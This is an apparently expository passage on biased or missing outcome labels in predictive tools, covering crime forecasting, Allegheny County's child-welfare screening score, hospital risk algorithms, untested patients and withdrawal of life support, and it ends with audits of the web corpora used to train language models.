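Das, Banerjee and Sun (2025), in *Likelihood-Free Estimation for Spatiotemporal Hawkes processes with missing data*, instead account for missing reports while training the model. Their method estimates the parameters of the crime process, simulates crimes from them and deletes some to match each district's known reporting rate. It trains a neural network to distinguish the remaining crimes from the reports in the training data, and adjusts the parameters to make the two harder to tell apart. On simulated data for Bogotá, the method identified eight of the ten squares with the most *reported* crime, and an average of about seven and a half across 27 variations of the crime process. Those scores do not measure how well it would find the squares with the most actual crime. The method was also trained on 10,000 independent simulated histories of the city, whereas a real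 police department has only one.

The method needs to know the reporting rates in advance, because 20 reports could mean 40 crimes with half reported or 200 with a tenth reported. Wu and Frias-Martinez try to infer the rates from census data. One part of their model predicts true crime from past crimes and people's movements, and another predicts the reporting rate from local conditions, such as poverty and unemployment for property crime. They train both parts together until their product matches reported crime, then forecast with the first part alone.

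They tested the model on 2020 data from Austin, Baltimore, Chicago and Minneapolis. Each comparison covered one city, one measure of fairness and one minority group. The correction reduced unfairness in 69% of comparisons for property crime and 85% for violent crime. It usually made the forecasts less accurate. In Baltimore, the F1 score, which combines missed hot spots and false alarms in a number from 0 to 1, fell from 0.405 to 0.386 for property crime and from 0.410 to 0.366 for violent crime. But the researchers could check the forecasts only against reported crime, so a forecast that correctly predicted unreported crime would have counted as a mistake.

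This approach relies on a strong assumption about which conditions affect reporting and which affect crime. If poverty both raises crime and lowers reporting, the model may fail to separate the two effects. It might also learn the wrong relationship between poverty and reporting in a city like Bogotá, where the district with the lowest reporting rate is wealthy.

Surveys avoid that assumption, but they would have to be very large. Bogotá's map has nearly 900 squares. If 12% of residents were victims, finding 100 victims in each square would require interviewing more than 700,000 people, compared with the 10,000 in the existing survey. Interviewers would also need to ask where each crime happened, because victimisation surveys usually record where victims live.

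The reporting rates would then need regular updates. In *A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026), which models crime policy in Bolivia, the chance that someone reports a crime depends on trust in institutions. A reform that improves trust can therefore increase police records even if crime stays the same. If a forecast still used the old reporting rate, it would count the extra reports as extra crime, and police would send more patrols.

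A department without good survey data could look for crime records that may be unreliable. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) compares each area's pattern of reports with those of similar areas and flags the ones that differ. This could help a department decide where to spend a limited survey budget. The method does not estimate how much crime goes unreported, and an area may stand out because its crime really is unusual.

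## Child-welfare screening in Allegheny County: families outside the public records

Child welfare agencies know far more about some of the families reported to them than about others. Governments hold long files on people who use public health care, welfare and drug treatment, but little on people who pay for similar help privately. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used such files since August 2016 to score families reported to its child welfare hotline.

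### From a phone call to a score

The hotline receives about 15,000 calls a year. Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate allegations of abuse, but lets it dismiss reports of less immediate risks, such as neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use. These discretionary reports make up about 82% of the total, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023). The Allegheny Family Screening Tool helps staff decide which discretionary reports to investigate.

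Screeners could already look up a family's records, but each call came with hundreds of items to read. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) explains that the county wanted a single score for cases where the caller's information was incomplete or inconclusive. Liu and colleagues report that the score draws on a system linking 21 sources, including child protection files, publicly funded mental health and addiction services, and jail bookings. The score does not use what the caller tells the screener.

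The tool estimates the chance that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years. On its web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services instead describes the score as the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm". Removal is a proxy label for harm. Some harmed children stay at home, and a family may get help that makes removal unnecessary.

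The software converts each child's estimate into a score from 1 to 20. Each score originally covered about 5% of the children in the developers' test data. Fewer than half of children with a score of 20 end up in foster care. Screeners see only the highest score in the household, or a label based partly on it. Under the rules in force in 2023, a score of 18 or more in a household with a child under 16 required an investigation unless a supervisor overrode it. The tool recommended dismissing a call if every score was 12 or lower and every child was at least seven. Screeners decided the remaining calls themselves.

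### Families who leave few records

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 families reported for neglect, 200 have a parent who has received treatment for addiction. A judge would remove a child from 15% of these 200 families, regardless of who paid for the treatment, and from 5% of the other 800. The county has records only of publicly funded treatment, and these records are its model's only input.

| | Families | True chance of removal | Treatment on record | Predicted chance |
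|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent treated at public expense | 150 | 15% | Yes | 15% |
| Parent treated privately | 50 | 15% | No | 5.6% |
| No treatment | 800 | 5% | No | 5.6% |

The model has no data to distinguish between the 850 families without a record, so it gives each of them the group's average risk of 5.6%. A privately treated family therefore gets a much lower score than a publicly treated family with the same problem and the same risk. If the county investigated every family with a score above 10%, it would visit all 150 publicly treated families and none of the 50 privately treated ones.

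In this example, the higher score is accurate, and the model underestimates the risk in privately treated families. But the higher score could also be wrong if caseworkers and judges remove children more readily from families with a public record, because the model would then count that habit as extra danger.

For *The Devil is in the Details*, the American Civil Liberties Union looked for this pattern in the real tool, using training data from 2010 to 2014, the weights of the version in use in 2021 and three months of that version's scores. Among people whose inputs were otherwise identical, those in cases where the alleged perpetrator had a record in the county's behavioural health database scored up to three points higher, enough to move a household from 15 to the threshold of 18.

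Some inputs record whether anyone in the household has *ever* been in jail, on juvenile probation or eligible for certain public benefits. A family can't erase this history by changing its behaviour. At least one of the benefits inputs applied to 97% of households with a Black member and 80% of other households. For jail, the figures were 65% and 40%.

According to Liu and colleagues, the tool's creators defend the broad use of public records as a way to improve accuracy. In the example, dropping the treatment record would give every family a score of 7%, which is even-handed but less informative. The real tool has many other inputs. When the ACLU retrained it without the behavioural health records, the "ever" inputs and the juvenile probation records, its ability to rank children by their chance of removal hardly changed. The ranking measure fell by less than 0.01 from 0.739. This weakens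 the accuracy defence for those inputs, although the measure is an average and could hide a larger loss for some kinds of family. The measure also counts removal as the correct outcome, so it can't show which inputs help to find children in danger.

### Calls that nobody investigated

The developers trained the tool's second version on calls that screeners had chosen to investigate, so its labels cover only a selected group, as outcomes for released defendants do. If screeners use the allegation, which is not an input to the model, to pick out the riskier calls, the model will tend to overstate the risk in the calls they dismiss.

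Comparing strict and lenient decision-makers, as researchers did with New York's judges, can't supply outcomes for calls that every screener would dismiss. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, by De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, proposes using the screeners' agreement on such calls as evidence about the missing outcomes.

1. Train a model to predict whether screeners will investigate a call. Every call has a recorded decision, so this model has no missing labels.
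2. Find the calls that have less than a 5% chance of investigation.
3. Add these calls to the training data with the label "no removal".
4. Optionally, weight each case by one divided by its chance of having a label, so that investigated calls also represent similar calls that screeners dismissed.
5. Train the risk model on the combined data.

Suppose screeners receive 100 calls about families with similar files, investigate three and dismiss 97. If one investigation leads to a removal, a model trained only on investigated calls would estimate the risk at 33%. Adding the 97 dismissed calls as "no removal" would lower the estimate to 1%.

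The researchers tried the method on the first call about each of 47,305 children in Allegheny County. It made little difference to the model's overall performance, because screeners rarely dismissed calls consistently, and the ordinary model already gave low scores to most of the calls they did dismiss consistently. The researchers then altered the data so that screeners confidently and correctly dismissed many more calls. The ordinary model did badly on those calls, and the method's added labels corrected much of the problem. The method is therefore most useful where experts often agree.

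### Learning from agreement that a child needs a visit

In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues extended the method to calls that screeners almost always investigate. A history of drug abuse may justify a visit even when removal is unlikely, and a model trained only on removals would give such a family a low score. The new version uses the screeners' decision as the label wherever they agree on whether to investigate, and removal everywhere else.

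Only one screener handles each call, and staff on night or weekend shifts get different kinds of calls. Apparent agreement among screeners could therefore be one person's habit. To check this, the researchers calculated how each prediction would change if one screener's decisions counted slightly more. They treated a prediction as reflecting agreement only if it did not depend heavily on a few screeners.

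They tested the new model on 46,544 calls, looking at the quarter of investigated calls with the highest scores. Compared with a model trained on removals, it selected more calls in which the investigator confirmed the allegation or offered the family services, and it predicted removal about as well. The test could cover only investigated calls, so it does not show that the model is right about dismissed ones.

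The method assumes that experts are correct when they agree. De-Arteaga and colleagues tested this assumption with emergency hospital records and 20 simulated experts who chose patients for priority care. The ordinary model learned from hospital admissions, which missed some patients with urgent needs. The table shows how often each model ranked a patient who needed priority above one who did not.

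| Simulated experts' bias | Ordinary model | Model that also learned from agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the experts turned away every woman | 79.5% | 81.6% |
| All turned away 80% of women who needed priority | 79.5% | 80.7% |
| All turned away every woman | 79.5% | 60.2% |

The method tolerated a strong bias as long as experts sometimes decided the other way. When they were unanimous, it treated their prejudice as expertise. A large change in the share of women selected gave some warning. That share fell by 59 percentage points relative to men in the worst case, compared with 10 and 19 in the others. In real data, such a change could also mean that the new labels had corrected an old error, so someone who knows the field has to judge which explanation is right.

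This weakness matters for families with few public records. If screeners dismissed almost all calls about them because their files looked clean, the method would label those families safe.

### Criticism and the county's replies

The county commissioned an ethics review before it introduced the tool. In its response, Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2019) agreed with the reviewers that it would be ethically problematic *not* to use the most accurate prediction available. This argument is only as strong as the measure of accuracy, which again depends on removals. According to the ACLU, the reviewers also noted that people might have no way to keep their records out of the databases.

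When *Wired* published an extract from Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, which discusses the tool, the county called key parts of it inaccurate. In a published reply, Eubanks (2018) also praised the department's openness during a year of reporting. Erin Dalton, the department's director, defended the tool on practical grounds in WHYY's *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns*, saying staff should not have to make some 15,000 of these decisions a year with very imperfect information.

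The Associated Press (2023) reported that the US Justice Department was examining whether the tool discriminated against families with disabilities, after several people filed civil rights complaints. The county said it had not heard from the department. The ACLU twice asked the county in early 2023 for comment on the ACLU's audit and had received none when it published.

A household's risk level depends on the highest score among its children. If three children in a family score 5, 10 and 18, the whole family counts as high risk, even if the alleged victim is the child who scored 5. The audit found that under the 2023 rules, 33% of households with a Black member would have counted as high risk, compared with 20% of other households. The developers had mostly tested the tool on individual children, so their results did not show how it would perform on households.

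### Racial disparities after the tool arrived

Two studies of the county's data found that racial gaps narrowed after the county introduced its screening tool. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, of Stanford University, evaluated the tool for the county by comparing about 31,000 children reported before it was introduced with about 20,000 reported between October 2019 and March 2021. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) studied the same change in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*. Their 2023 draft used a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes over time in groups that a policy affects differently. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped develop the tool.

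The county's summary gives these reductions in the gap between Black and white children, using the 2023 results for Rittenhouse and colleagues.

| Decision | Stanford evaluation | Rittenhouse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation | 32%, not significant | 46% |
| Opening a case for services | 92% | 91% |
| Removal | 100% within six months, not significant | 73% within three months |

Abuse allegations are a useful comparison because the county must investigate them all, without using the tool. The gap in opening cases shrank by only 15% for those reports, which suggests that the tool or the policies around it helped narrow the gap for other reports. But the Stanford evaluation compared children with similar risk scores. If public records raise Black families' scores, equal treatment at each score can still mean more investigations of Black families. The later period also included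 the pandemic.

Screeners' freedom to disagree with the score seems to have helped reduce racial disparities. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) reports that the tool's recommendations were more racially unequal than the workers' decisions. This is compatible with the gaps having narrowed, because workers with a score can treat families more equally than they did before or than the score alone would.

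### A randomized trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a stronger test of a similar tool in a large Colorado county. The same team built both tools, and both predicted removal within two years, but the Colorado tool relied mainly on past contact with child protection. Between November 2020 and March 2022, a computer randomly selected which families' scores the screening teams could see. The trial covered 4,681 children.

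The researchers measured harm with hospital records from the whole state, which include children whose families nobody investigated, so the results did not depend on whom the agency chose to visit. When teams could see the score, hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children (p = 0.068). An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment also fell, by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The trial found no significant effect on removals, but it was too small to detect even a fairly large one.

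The teams did not investigate more families overall, or more children with high scores. They seem to have used the score as a quick summary of a family's past, which left them more time to consider the new allegation. Grimon and Mills estimate that investigating strictly by score would have worked less well. These results are good evidence for giving experienced staff a score, but they give little support to a rule that high scores trigger investigations.

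The evidence on race is weaker. Among children with below-median scores, teams without the tool investigated Black children far more often than other children, while teams with it investigated the two groups at similar rates, but the trial included only 170 Black children. The estimated reductions in health disparities by race, ethnicity, sex and income were large but not statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported these reductions as highly significant because of a software error, and the county's 2023 summary lists them as significant.

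Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, found a similar independence in transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores and ignored those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they usually kept their own decision, saying that the algorithm gave too much weight to the past and had too little information about the present. This habit limits both the harm from misleading scores and the benefit from good ones.

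### The tool in 2026

Allegheny County still uses the tool. The county says on its website that the score supports screeners and supervisors, who combine it with their own judgement when deciding whether to investigate, offer services or take a less intrusive step. The county has revised the model several times since 2016. The third version, in use when the ACLU published its audit in 2023, included diagnoses of mental and behavioural disorders among its inputs.

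## Hospital risk scores: patients whose illness was not recorded

Hospitals, like Allegheny County, have the most data on people who use a lot of services, so a sick patient who receives little care can look healthy. Doctors' decisions about whom to test and, in intensive care, how long to continue treatment also affect which illnesses and recoveries appear in the data.

### Spending as a measure of illness

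American hospitals and insurers run care-management programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so many organizations use commercial risk scores to choose patients. By industry estimates, these tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the largest of them in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*.

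The researchers obtained the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software was trained to predict a patient's total medical spending in one year from the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs. It did not use race. Patients at or above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and the hospital asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

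At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, among patients with equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

The score was nevertheless well calibrated for its label. In the top 5% of scores, average spending was $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. The gap in health arose because hospitals and insurers spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions.

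As an invented example, suppose each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of spending for a white patient and $1,600 for a Black patient. If the programme admits anyone with predicted spending of at least $8,000, a white patient qualifies with four conditions but a Black patient needs five, even if the predictions are accurate.

Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the spending gap. Even with insurance, poorer patients may lack transport or be unable to take time off work. Doctors may treat Black patients differently, and some Black patients distrust the health system. They cite a trial in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when researchers randomly assigned them a Black doctor. Black patients also had lower costs for surgery and specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

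### Replacing the label

To test the effect of the label, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way on two-thirds of the data. One predicted total costs, another avoidable costs from emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third how many chronic conditions would flare up. The table shows what the 3% of patients each model scored highest accounted for in the remaining third of the data.

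| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled Black patients' share of the high-risk group. The new model was worse at finding expensive patients, but it found more of the illness the programme was meant to manage.

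To calculate the study's best-known figure, a rise in Black patients' share from 17.7% to 46.5%, the researchers started with the patients whom the commercial score had selected. They replaced healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the white and Black patients at the cutoff were equally ill. These swaps used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which a model would not have when making its predictions. The 46.5% is therefore a better measure of the original disparity than of the effect of training a model on a new label.

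Doctors did little to correct the score. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% under random selection among people with similar scores, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health from the same score bands would have raised the figure to 26.9%.

After the researchers shared their results, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. A new label that combined health and cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The manufacturer kept the same inputs and training process, so the improvement came from the label.

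The new label still leaves out chronic conditions that no doctor has diagnosed. Black patients in the study were sicker but had fewer outpatient visits than White patients, 4.31 a year compared with 4.94, so doctors may have missed more of their illnesses. If so, the true health gap was larger than the study measured. The programme also assumes that the sickest patients benefit most from extra help, which researchers cannot test by counting illnesses.

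Obermeyer's team later worked with the developer on a fix, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, and Obermeyer called on manufacturers to audit their products before using them on patients. No study cited here has repeated the comparison on the scores hospitals use now, so it is unclear how widely the industry has changed its labels. In *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care*, Runquist (2026) warns that American health systems are adopting AI faster than they are building the oversight needed to detect unequal treatment. As federal requirements narrow, Runquist wants hospital leaders to audit tools before buying them and offers model clauses for vendor contracts.

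### Patients who never had a test

Hospitals can't switch to a better label for patients who have none. Test results are selective labels, meaning they exist only for patients whom doctors chose to test. Doctors often make that choice for reasons that aren't in the patient's record, such as how much pain the patient seemed to be in.

Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024), in *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing*, model the disease and the decision to test together:

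r = Xβ + Z

P(disease) = s(r)

P(test) = s(αr + Xδ)

Here X is the information in the file, Z is the information only the doctor sees, and s is a function that turns any number into a probability. The number α controls how steeply testing rises with risk. The weights δ capture reasons for testing other than risk, such as a national screening policy or poor access to care.

Many combinations of these unknowns fit the same records, so the researchers add medical knowledge. One addition, the prevalence constraint, fixes the share of the whole population that has the disease. In their breast cancer data, 51% of women had a mammogram, and 3% of those women received a cancer diagnosis. Tested women with cancer therefore made up about 1.5% of the whole group. Without outside information, the overall rate could be anywhere from 1.5%, if no untested woman had cancer, to 50.5%, if all of them did.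 National statistics suggested an overall rate of 2%. If q is the rate among untested women, then

0.51 × 3% + 0.49 × q = 2%

and q is about 1%. The answer is sensitive to the outside figure. An overall rate of 2.5% would double q to about 2%.

The constraint can also correct a false pattern. In an invented example, doctors test 100 of 1,000 women under 35, mostly because of worrying signs, and find six cancers. They routinely test 900 of 1,000 women in their early forties and find 27. Cancer appears twice as common in the younger women, at 6% against 3%. But if 2% of all 2,000 women have cancer, there are 40 cases, and only seven are among the 1,000 untested women. If untested women have the same risk at both ages, the overall rates are about 1.2% for the younger group and 2.8% for the older one.

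The other addition, the expertise constraint, assumes that some recorded traits affect testing only through risk. For example, a doctor might have no reason to consider a woman's height except its link with cancer. The relationship between height and testing then provides evidence about how height relates to risk, and the file records whether each woman was tested.

To show why such knowledge helps, let c be the quantity that it fixes and θ any other unknown in the model. A standard identity gives

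average Var(θ | c) = Var(θ) − Var(E[θ | c])

The variance of θ measures the uncertainty about θ. The last term cannot be negative, so on average learning c never increases that uncertainty, and reduces it whenever the best estimate of θ depends on c. This result concerns only precision, so if the supplied value of c is wrong, the model may give a narrow range around a wrong answer.

### The breast cancer application

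Balachandar and colleagues applied the method to 54,746 women aged 45 or under in UK Biobank, a large British health database. They used seven kinds of information, including genetic risk, age and earlier biopsies. Among tested women whose data were not used in training, 6.0% of those in the highest fifth of predicted risk had cancer, compared with 1.8% of those in the lowest fifth.

Some untested women came back for later visits, which allowed a partial check on the predictions for them. Of these women, 4.1% of the highest-risk fifth and 1.6% of the lowest-risk fifth had since been diagnosed with cancer. The model ranked a woman with cancer above one without it 63% of the time in both groups, which is modest but similar to established breast cancer scores. Women who return may differ from those who don't, so the check doesn't cover every untested woman.

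The model also estimated hidden risk, meaning risk that doctors might have known about from information beyond the file. Among women with the highest estimates, 15.6% had a mother or sister with breast cancer, compared with 7.5% of those with the lowest. The researchers had withheld family history from the model, so this difference is good evidence that the estimates captured real risk. The results also suggested that women with high genetic risk had fewer tests than their risk warranted.

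*Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing* compares the method with simpler ones. A model trained only on tested women predicted that cancer risk rises with age and then falls sharply, which contradicts medical evidence. Giving more weight to tested women who resembled untested ones did not remove the error, because reweighting cannot account for information missing from the file. A model trained with every untested woman counted as healthy produced a plausible age trend, but it ranked women correctly only 60% of the time.

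Raising or lowering the assumed number of cancers among untested women by half changed the model's weights only slightly. A hospital can therefore use a rough prevalence estimate to decide whom to test first, but it needs a more accurate one to tell a patient her actual chance of cancer.

### When a forecast leads to the death it predicted

American hospitals admit more than 150,000 people a year after resuscitation from cardiac arrest, many of them in a coma. If doctors see no prospect of recovery, families usually agree to withdraw life support. The patient then dies, so nobody can learn whether the doctors were right.

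Suppose that 100 patients have the same worrying brain scan and 20 of them would recover with continued treatment. Doctors withdraw treatment from 90, who die. The other ten are typical of the group, so two recover. A model that counts every death as a failure to recover puts the chance of recovery at 2% instead of 20%. If the hospital then withdraws treatment from anyone with a chance below 5%, the next set of records will contain no recoveries among patients with this scan.

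Leaving out the 90 patients would give the right answer here only because the remaining ten were typical. Doctors usually continue treatment for patients with better prospects, so the patients who remain are usually not typical.

In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) asked experts to estimate the missing outcomes. They studied 2,391 comatose patients treated at one American hospital between 2010 and 2022. Of these, 620 woke and left hospital alive, and 340 remained unresponsive or suffered brain death. The other 1,431 had uncertain outcomes. Doctors had withdrawn life support from 867 of them because of a poor neurological outlook, and 564 had died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, in some cases perhaps after doctors had limited their treatment.

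Thirty-eight specialists from several countries reviewed these 1,431 cases in small groups by video. They saw the brain scans and could ask questions about the records. Each specialist then independently estimated the probability that the patient would have woken and left hospital alive if life support had continued, choosing one of seven ranges from no chance to more than 50%.

| Experts' estimates for a patient | Patients | Share |
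|---|---|---|
| All below 1% | 518 | 36.2% |
| Some below 1%, some at least 1% | 686 | 47.9% |
| All at least 1% | 227 | 15.9% |

At least one expert put the chance of recovery at 1% or more in 63.8% of cases. At least one put it at 10% or more in only 14.2% of cases, and all of them did so in only 18 cases. These estimates don't show that most of the patients would have lived, but they do undermine the common research practice of treating every such death as proof that recovery was impossible.

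The researchers also included 30 patients who had recovered, without revealing the outcome, and every estimate for them was above 25%. This shows that experts recognize patients with good prospects, but it doesn't show how accurate they are about patients with doubtful ones. The experts knew that the patients with uncertain outcomes had died, and they had trained in hospitals where withdrawing treatment hides the same mistakes.

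### Training on the experts' estimates

In *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025) trained ten models, each with a different method of handling unknown outcomes. Some methods used the experts' estimates and some did not. All ten models ranked patients with known outcomes about equally well, but they disagreed about the others. For 19.6% of patients with unknown outcomes, at least one model put the chance of recovery at 1% or less while another put it above 10%. Doctors often use 1% as a threshold when they discuss withdrawing treatment, so the choice of method could affect whether a patient lives.

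Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, used the ratings that Elmer's team had collected to examine this problem more closely. Their data covered 2,497 patients, 1,068 with known outcomes and 1,429 without. Each patient in the second group had three to five expert estimates, which the researchers averaged. They trained a neural network to minimize

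error on known outcomes + λ × (average squared gap from the experts' estimates)

A larger λ gives the experts more influence. The researchers also varied how heavily the model weighted patients with known poor outcomes. For comparison, they trained a decision-tree model that used the experts' averages directly as labels.

| Model | Correct ranking, known outcomes | Squared error, known outcomes | Average gap from experts, unknown outcomes |
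|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, known outcomes only | 88.2% | 0.116 | 41 points |
| Decision trees with experts' averages | 87.8% | 0.173 | 16 points |
| Neural network, moderate expert influence | 88.3% | 0.230 | 12 points |
| Neural network, strong expert influence | 88.4% | 0.407 | 5 points |

A hospital that checked only how well the models ranked patients with known outcomes would see almost no difference between them. But for patients without known outcomes, the first model's predictions differed from the experts' estimates by an average of 41 percentage points, mostly because it predicted much lower risk than they did.

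Shen and colleagues present the choice as a trade-off between the two groups. Moving towards the experts made predictions much less accurate for patients with known outcomes. Of these patients, 68% recovered, so giving each of them a 68% chance of recovery would produce a squared error of 0.218. The moderate network's error was higher than that. Part of the loss of accuracy came from the extra weight on poor outcomes, which were counted eight times for the moderate network and 32 times for the strong one. This made recovery look rarer than it was. The strong network also gave low chances of recovery to patients who had recovered, so a hospital that acted on its probabilities could cause more of the deaths that the researchers want to avoid.

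Some of the trade-off is unavoidable, because patients have not yet been divided into the two groups when they arrive. Suppose 100 patients have identical early records. Treatment continues for 40, of whom 28 recover, and experts give the other 60 an average 5% chance of recovery, equivalent to three more recoveries. If the experts are right, the best forecast for the next such patient is a 31% chance of recovery. That is too low for the first group and too high for the second, but it is the number a doctor needs before deciding on treatment.

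### What each remedy requires

Changing the label from spending to illness required no new data because the hospital already had the diagnoses, and researchers could immediately test the new model on other patients. The main obstacle was that spending is easy to measure and many buyers want to reduce it. Changing the label is the easiest remedy, but it works only if the records contain a better measure for nearly everyone.

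A hospital needs a disease rate for untested patients from a source that doesn't depend on its doctors' decisions to test. Blood surveys and autopsy studies can sometimes provide one. National cancer statistics are less independent because they count only diagnosed cases. The undercount would be largest for groups that doctors rarely test. A single national rate also can't reveal underdiagnosis in one group, so a hospital concerned about unequal access would need a separate rate for each group.

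Expert judgement is the remedy that takes the most work and is the hardest to check. Elmer and colleagues used 1,032 hours of specialists' time, or about 43 minutes for each patient with an uncertain outcome. As with Allegheny County's call screeners, agreement among experts might reflect a shared mistake. Schoeffer and colleagues therefore recommend building tools that predict something else that is useful to doctors and has a knowable true answer.

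In some regions, withdrawing life support is forbidden or rare. Hospitals there can observe what happens to patients who would have been taken off life support elsewhere, much as lenient judges' cases show what happens to defendants whom stricter judges would jail. But Elmer and colleagues caution that doctors in these regions may still give less intensive treatment to patients they expect to die.

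## Web text: what the corpora contain and whose writing the filters remove

The developers of a language model usually cannot say who wrote the text in its web corpus, because they start with pages that a program copied from millions of websites. A common source is Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that publishes a new crawl of the web about once a month, usually with more than two billion pages. Zhang, Tang and colleagues estimate in *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) that 45% of Common Crawl's text is in English and 5% in Chinese.

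### From crawl to corpus

Developers turn crawls into a corpus in several steps, which can come in a different order.

1. **Extract the text.** A program takes the main text from each page and drops menus and adverts. Common Crawl also supplies ready-made text, but *MoganBert-TR* (2026), on a Turkish language model, explains that its developers avoided this version because it still contains menus and other clutter.
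2. **Detect the language.** A classifier estimates the probability that a page is in the right language, and developers drop pages below a cutoff.
3. **Remove duplicates.** For the English corpus in *CuraWeb* (2026), which draws on twelve years of crawls, this step reduced 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion.
4. **Filter.** Blocklists of web addresses remove spam and pornography sites, which cost the same corpus another 2.3 billion documents. Simple rules drop very short pages. Word lists and classifiers look for toxic text, and other classifiers score each page for quality. Some developers also remove personal information, as *K2-V2* (2025) describes.
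5. **Mix.** Developers decide how much of each source to use and which pages to repeat. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a corpus that began with 252.6 billion crawled documents and gives extra weight to those with high quality scores.

Selecting for quality can remove most of a corpus. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) presents a corpus of 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Its educational subset has 1.3 trillion, so selecting pages that look educational discards more than 90% of the text.

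### What auditors found

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) is an early audit of C4, an English corpus made from a single web crawl in April 2019. The audit used web addresses to trace where the text came from. The largest single source was Google's patent site, which includes machine translations of foreign patents, so software wrote some of the English text in the corpus.

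In a sample of 175,000 pages, 51.3% were on servers in the United States. India had 3.4% as many pages as the US, and Nigeria had 0.03% as many, although both countries have tens of millions of English speakers. Many websites use data centres abroad, so a server's location is a weak guide to where an author lives, and the gap in who wrote the pages may be much smaller.

Addresses also reveal little about the pages' content. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025) describes a searchable index of 1.5 terabytes of German, French, Italian and Swiss German text from FineWeb-2, a multilingual successor to FineWeb. The index lists every document in which each word occurs and the word's position there, so a computer can usually find a phrase in a fraction of a second without rereading the corpus. Earlier researchers had relied on samples. One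 study cited in the paper examined 1% of a crawl and found hate speech on 2% to 6% of pages.

They searched for slurs and insults from a published list. The top results for a rude German phrase meaning "shut up" included a website that collects sayings and a shop selling a mug printed with the phrase. They also searched for "vaccines cause autism" in part of an English corpus that had passed a filter for educational quality. Of the nine results printed in the paper, two promoted the claim, and the others rejected it or covered court cases about it. An index can find every page that contains a phrase, but someone has to read the pages to learn which ones endorse it. The two anti-vaccine pages show that a filter for educational quality can let falsehoods through.

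For *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025), Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues indexed 8.6 trillion of the 15.2 trillion tokens used to train Apertus, an open Swiss model. One of their lists of obscene words had 403 entries for English but only 14 for Filipino, so a low count of obscene words in Filipino text might only reflect the shorter list.

### Finding spam without a word list

Word lists work especially badly on Chinese spam, because gambling and pornography sites use slang and keep changing their names. "Old driver", for example, can mean someone who shares pornography. The Chinese terms for "Philippines" and "apply for a PhD" are harmless separately, but joined in that order they are the name of a gambling brand.

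Zhang and colleagues therefore generated the list from the corpus itself, using a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens before a model processes it. To train a common type of tokenizer, a computer starts with single characters, joins the most frequent pair of neighbours into one token, and repeats the joining step thousands of times. In a corpus full of video sites, the four characters 在线观看 ("watch online") might first become two pairs, 在线 and 观看, and then a single token. Any phrase that websites repeat often enough will enter the vocabulary, even if the auditors have never heard of it.

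A small sample is enough because the method is designed to find common phrases. If a phrase occurs a million times in a corpus, a 0.25% sample should contain about 2,500 copies, enough to detect it and estimate how common it is. A phrase that occurs 400 times would appear in the sample about once, and the tokenizer would miss it. In a test, a 0.25% sample recovered 77% of the tokens from the full text, and its estimates of how much text fell into each category were off by about 4%. Using the sample made the audit 148 times faster.

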